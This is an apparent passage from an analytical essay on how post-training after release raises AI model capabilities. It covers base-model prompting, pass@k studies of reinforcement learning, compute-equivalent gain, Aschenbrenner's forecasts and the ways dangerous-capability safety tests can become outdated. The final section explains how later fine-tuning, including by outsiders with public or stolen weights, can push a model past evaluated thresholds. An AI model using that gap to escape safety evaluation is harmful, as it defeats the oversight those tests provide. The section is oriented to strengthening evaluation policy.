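Better prompting closed about a quarter of the average gap. It closed half the gap on GPQA, but that result is weak evidence about scientific ability. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and the base models scored below that even with examples in the prompt. Much of the apparent gain on GPQA comes from getting the model to name an option at all.

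Rank and colleagues included ten worked examples for GSM8K even in the chat format, and the score still more than doubled when they removed that format. A base model has seen few conversations in this format, so it often fails to produce an answer that the scoring program can read.

*RSI-Prime* (2026) lists scores with a similar gap for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B, on a later version of the benchmark. The base version scores 15.5 overall and the official version 61.2. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, the base version gets one right and the official version gets sixteen.

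Function calling is the most instructive row because examples in the prompt barely helped. Yet when Rank and colleagues gave an AI agent up to ten hours on a single H100 chip to post-train Google's Gemma 3 4B for the function-calling test, the model scored 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. Since brief training was enough to bring out an ability that prompting had not, a poor score from a prompted base model, including METR's 5%, is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

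On average, the best agent scored 23.2% in the March 2026 paper and 27.9% in the later conference version of *PostTrainBench*, far below the official models' 51.1%. The official models' developers used thousands of chip-hours and also had to produce a general-purpose model. The agents specialised in one test at a time and still barely improved AIME scores, so competition mathematics seems to require much more than learning the answer format.

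### Whether post-training reveals abilities or creates them

Lambert thinks post-training mostly extracts and strengthens useful behaviour that the base model already has. He compares it to a Formula 1 season, where teams start with a new chassis and engine and then gain a lot of speed by refining everything else. His best evidence is the efficiency of reinforcement learning. One team had tried to teach a model mathematics with up to 14.3 million written examples, but a model can get much further by trying different approaches to a few thousand problems and learning which ones work. So few problems are unlikely to contain all the mathematics that the model goes on to use.

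He rejects a stronger version of this idea, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that later training teaches it mainly which style to use. Learning to reason at length before answering changes far more than style. He also accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but writes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, since examples of it may have appeared in the pre-training data.

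Researchers have tried to get at this by giving the base model many attempts. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If the model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem in one try, its chance of solving it within $k$ independent tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the easy one in 30% of attempts and the hard one in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 90% on the easy problem but lowers it to zero on the hard one.

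| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

An ordinary benchmark reports something like the first row, where the trained model looks nearly three times as good. With a hundred attempts, the base model is well ahead. If training had left the success rate on the hard problem at 2%, both models would score 93% with a hundred attempts. If training had taught the model to solve a problem that the base model never solves, the trained model would stay ahead no matter how many attempts both had.

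*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the pattern in the table by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

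A model with hundreds of tries at a mathematics problem may hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model rarely solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it got right, and to 5 of 6 such AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The base models also overtook the trained ones in coding, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

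In mathematics, Yue and colleagues began with raw base models, but in coding and visual reasoning they began with models that already had some post-training. The coding and visual reasoning comparisons are therefore closer to an update of GPT-4 after its release, and they too suggest that extra reinforcement learning made models more reliable at producing solutions they could already reach.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to reinforcement learning as developers then practised it, and they found a different result for distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. Post-training can therefore add abilities, at least when the training data contain reasoning that the base model would not have produced. Training on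 human-written solutions might also add abilities.

Researchers at Nvidia disputed the finding about reinforcement learning in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Gains were largest where the starting model was weak. The starting model was a distilled version of Qwen, so the comparison shows what long training can add to a model that has already been post-trained, as when a developer updates a released product.

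*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supports Nvidia's position and proposes using a curriculum to get past the base model's limits. Practice on easier problems may raise a model's success rate on a harder one just above zero, which gives reinforcement learning some successful attempts to reinforce.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports broader data from a test in which models call functions over several turns of a conversation. The scores apparently measure coverage, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in several attempts. The post-trained model scored higher than its base model in 11 of 13 pairs from the Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, and the difference was clear in nine. Ministral 3 3B's score, for example, rose from 0.240 to 0.615. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics.

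Size seems to matter, however, as the two exceptions, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, were the largest models of their series in the comparison. Gemma's base version led by 0.905 to 0.835, while the Qwen base model's lead could be chance. A large base model may already be able to do most of these tasks if it gets enough tries, while a small one needs the training. These models had gone through their makers' whole post-training, which can include distillation, so their results don't directly contradict a finding about reinforcement learning alone.

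If Yue and colleagues are right about a given model, the ability was there before post-training, as Aschenbrenner's phrase "latent capability" suggests, and the base model's score with many attempts gives a rough ceiling on what reinforcement learning can bring out. If the Nvidia researchers are right, part of the gain was not latent, and nobody could have predicted that part by sampling from the base model, however many times they tried.

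Whether training created an ability or strengthened an existing one depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. A base model that solves a problem once in 100,000 tries has only about a 0.3% chance of solving it within 256, so a test of that size would almost always miss the ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution if the number of samples were astronomically large, but argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic limit. By that standard, raising a success rate from one in 100,000 to one in two counts as creating an ability, though the training only strengthened something the model could already do.

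Outsiders can't run this test on GPT-4, because OpenAI has not released the base model's weights.

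## What post-release gains mean for forecasts and safety tests

A forecaster wants to know how a gain from post-training compares with the gain from pre-training a larger model. Test scores can't settle this, because ten more points on MATH and ten more on a knowledge test may be very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement. Finding it takes four steps:

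1. Train a model with compute $C$, as efficiently as possible, and measure its score $p$ without the technique.
2. Measure the score $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute but using the technique.
3. Estimate $C'$, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide, so that the CEG is $C'/C$.

Davidson and colleagues looked for published cases in which a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it, and ran no experiments themselves. Each case gives a lower limit on the technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG). In one case, OpenAI researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each school arithmetic problem and used a second, fine-tuned model to choose the best. With this help, a 6-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter one that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the CEG is above 26.

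Where no such pair existed, they sometimes assumed that each multiplication of compute adds the same number of points. If $k$ times the compute adds $\Delta_k$ points and the technique adds $\Delta$, then

$$\mathrm{CEG} = k^{\Delta/\Delta_k}$$

Training the solution-checker on human judgments of every step, instead of only the final answer, added about 8 points on a mathematics test. A model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is $200^{8/20}$, or about 8. If the extra compute had added only 10 points, the same improvement would have a CEG of 69. A high CEG can therefore mean that the technique is very good or that more compute hardly helps on that test. For one combination of techniques on MATH, the formula gives 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues call some of their estimates of this kind implausibly high.

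"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" surveyed techniques for improving models after their initial training. Most of the techniques improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but some techniques could make each answer 100 or more times as expensive to produce. The survey also includes prompting, tools and scaffolding, which are not strictly post-training.

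The measured gain from post-training depends heavily on the test. InstructGPT, the GPT-3 assistant that OpenAI made with RLHF, has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 3,900 for following instructions and above 130 on a few language tests, including TruthfulQA, but it showed no gain on many other language tests. The figure for following instructions is the product of a gain of more than 30 from supervised fine-tuning and one of more than 130 from RLHF. It is based on human preferences, which RLHF trains a model to satisfy.

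METR's agent tests allow a very rough estimate of what GPT-4's post-release gains were worth in training compute. Post-training up to June 2023 raised its success rate by about 25 percentage points, roughly as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training compute differed about tenfold between those two generations. If 10 of the 25 points came after release, the formula equates the June update to $10^{10/25}$, or about 2.5, times the training compute. The compute figures are outside estimates, and the two generations differed in more than compute.

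### Aschenbrenner's three drivers

Aschenbrenner built his forecast by counting orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase counts as 1 and a threefold increase as about 0.5. He estimated that the compute used for leading models grew by 0.5 a year and that more efficient algorithms for making base models added another 0.5. For the four years after GPT-4, he expected a total of 3 to 6, with a best guess of about 5, or 100,000-fold. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken 4.5 to 6, so he expected another jump of similar size by the end of 2027. He thought that could be enough to automate the work of an AI researcher.

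Unhobbling is not in that sum. Aschenbrenner admitted that it was hard to put on the same scale, but thought its gains were at least roughly as large as those from compute or algorithmic efficiency. He cited the survey by Davidson and colleagues, which he summarised as finding gains of 5 to 30 times (0.7 to 1.5 orders of magnitude) on many benchmarks.

Gains from pre-training and post-training are hard to add together, because more pre-training raises scores on most tests, while teaching a model to use a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues warn that a technique with a CEG of 5 on one benchmark isn't as useful overall as five times the compute. They also suspect that techniques overlap. If they didn't, five techniques with a CEG of 10 each would multiply to 100,000, which equals Aschenbrenner's best guess for four years of gains in compute and algorithms combined.

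Critics of the essay objected that measuring unhobbling in orders of magnitude makes it look like a trend that will continue, although a developer can introduce chain of thought only once. They also complained that the idea is too flexible, because its defenders can blame any failure of a current model on some remaining hobble. The second complaint is fair for GPT-4, because outsiders can't examine its base model. With an open model, researchers can check whether the model already has the ability by sampling many answers or training the model briefly.

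A June 2025 audit of the essay's forecasts estimated unhobbling at a little over half an order of magnitude a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, equivalent to 1.6 to 8 times the compute. That range is too wide to be much evidence for or against the forecast. Much of the audit's evidence consisted of gains on single tests, such as the rise in DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME mathematics competition through reinforcement learning alone.

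### Counting the same gain twice

Almost all released models have gone through post-training, so a trend fitted to their scores already includes past gains from it. Suppose scores rise by 14 points a year and 4 of those points come from better post-training. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds 4 points a year for post-training will predict a rise of 18 points a year, counting the same 4 points twice. Adding points is justified only if post-training is about to improve faster.

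Aschenbrenner avoids counting unhobbling twice in his main calculation. His trend in algorithmic efficiency comes from studies of image classifiers and of how well language models predict text, which mostly leave out post-training. He also notes that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 included the change from base model to chatbot. Another jump of the same size therefore already requires about as much new unhobbling, and adding more on top of it would count the same gains twice.

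Some of his supporting evidence overlaps, however. To illustrate algorithmic efficiency, he estimates that the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH fell almost a thousandfold in under two years, from Google's Minerva to its Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both models had training beyond the base model, so part of the fall may be due to better post-training, which he also lists under unhobbling. He cautions that the cost of running a model may not track the efficiency of training it.

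*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, and its estimates are somewhat higher than those in earlier work. Better post-training could explain some of the difference, because it raises benchmark scores but does little to improve prediction of ordinary text.

### Converting gains into calendar time

Another way to judge a post-release gain is by how long the best available models would take to improve by the same amount. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score on its capabilities index, the ECI, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Before that, the trend for models without reasoning training was 6 points a year. The table uses Epoch's estimates from September 2026 and divides each gain by both rates.

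| Change | ECI gain | At 14 points a year | At 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1.4 | 5 weeks | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) to its March 2025 update | 4.0 | 3.4 months | 8 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 6.6 | 5.7 months | 13 months |

Epoch's mid-2026 estimates put GPT-4's gain at 1.8 points, or six to seven weeks of progress at the faster rate. The choice of trend matters more than the difference between these two sets of estimates.

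The uncertainty within each estimate is larger still. If the errors for the two GPT-4 versions are independent, the 90% interval for the gain runs from about −4 to +7 points. At 14 points a year, that is equivalent to between a loss of three and a half months and a gain of six months. The interval for DeepSeek's March update runs from about zero to 8 points. Only the gain from the step to R1 is clearly above zero, at roughly 3 to 10 points.

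The faster rate is also wrong for 2023 because it describes a period that began five months after the April 2024 Turbo came out. Even the slower trend fits GPT-4 badly. The March 2023 model scored about three points above Epoch's fitted line, and the April 2024 Turbo scored about two points below it. In the 13 months between them, the line rose by 7 points, but the highest score by any model rose by only 1.4, and Turbo set that new record. By this index, GPT-4's gain was small compared with the long-run trend but as large as the whole industry's advance over the same period.

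DeepSeek's results are better evidence about post-training, because V3, its March update and R1 share a base model. The update came 88 days after the original V3, and the faster trend would have added 3.4 points in that time. DeepSeek therefore roughly kept pace with the frontier for three months without a new base model. R1 gained more in 25 days, but part of its gain comes from using more computation per question, since it writes out long reasoning before it answers.

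### How far the gains can go

Davidson and colleagues expected further gains because many techniques had already improved on earlier ones, as step-by-step checking improved on checking final answers. Larger models also tended to benefit more from such techniques, including chain of thought. On this view, each new base model brings abilities that need their own post-training before users see them, so the gains continue as long as base models keep improving. However, they thought some techniques, such as taking the most common of many answers, might give only one-time gains.

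Results since 2024 suggest that gains will continue. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by how well each predicts later results. On three of four measures, the best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, with an initial jump followed by improvement two to three times as fast as that of other models. In June 2026, the leading model in Epoch AI's data was within a point of the trend that began in September 2024. GPT-4.5, which had far more pre-training than GPT-4 but no reasoning training, scored 137.6 in February 2025, five points below o1, released two months earlier.

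Post-training may not explain all of the acceleration. Heavier reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more computation per answer arrived within a few months of each other, so Epoch AI can't separate their effects. The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. Another Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, finds that progress became 90% faster from April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

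The gains may also be narrow. The three measures that sped up lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on in training. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

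Others expect the base model to set a limit, as Yue and colleagues' results with repeated attempts suggest. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how returns diminish within a training run, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate $R$ after reinforcement learning with compute $C$:

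$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ the compute that yields half the possible gain, and $B$ the steepness. A model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and a steepness of 1 reaches 40% at $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, 56% with ten times that compute and just under 60% with a hundred times. More compute alone soon adds little, but Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling was higher with some training recipes than with others, and higher for a larger model. Better methods could therefore keep producing gains even if each one has a limit.

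Aschenbrenner's forecast of unhobbling has held up well in its direction. In June 2024 he wrote that models mostly answered without reasoning first, couldn't use a computer and could work only on short tasks. He predicted that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and correct their mistakes. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later, and training for long agent tasks has since become routine. His description of unhobbling as often needing only a fraction of pre-training compute has held up less well, because developers now put far more compute into post-training than they did then. He forecast that a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company and completes projects over weeks, would arrive in 2027.

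### A safety test can go out of date

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons, before deciding whether and how to release them. Each test result applies only to the version and tools tested, and it can soon become outdated. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was followed 25 days later by a much stronger model built on the same base. Its weights were also public, so anyone with enough computing power could train it further.

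METR's example protocol for such tests therefore includes a safety margin to cover improvements that the developer makes before its next round of tests, and improvements by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they steal the weights. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it completes 50% of a set of tasks. If the developer expects further work to add 8 percentage points, as METR's improvements to its GPT-4 agent did, it should act when the model reaches 42%.

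METR's results give some guidance on how large the margin should be. Testing only the base model would have missed most of what GPT-4 could do as an agent, so testers should first train a model to follow instructions and act as an agent. METR found it hard to improve the model much beyond that point, which would justify a fairly small margin. But METR couldn't use reinforcement learning, and RadixArk later used it to more than double a finished model's score on one set of long tasks. A margin of 8 points therefore looks too low for tasks that someone deliberately trains on.

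Davidson and colleagues recommend that testers use the best available techniques and treat the result as a lower limit on the model's capabilities. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example of a buffer against later gains. The policy counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, and considered the warning threshold met once the model passed half the tasks. A developer that serves a model only through an API can perhaps use a smaller buffer, because it can monitor customers and cut off dangerous uses. It loses that control once the weights are public or stolen.

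Company policies have come to treat updates as a reason to test again. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had accumulated. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered incremental updates only if they brought unexpectedly large gains in capability, as well as significant changes to how people could use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights. A series of small updates could go untested if each is judged separately, but a time limit like Anthropic's would eventually require a test.

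Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a developer's later training of its own model is part of the same model's life cycle, so the developer's duties to assess and reduce serious risks continue after release. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice agree to update their safety report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through further post-training.

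The guidelines are much looser for outsiders who modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, they take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Davidson and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's training compute at about $50 million, so the threshold would be roughly $17 million. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would cost about $500,000, and some techniques in their survey needed less than 0.01%, which would be less than $5,000 for GPT-4.
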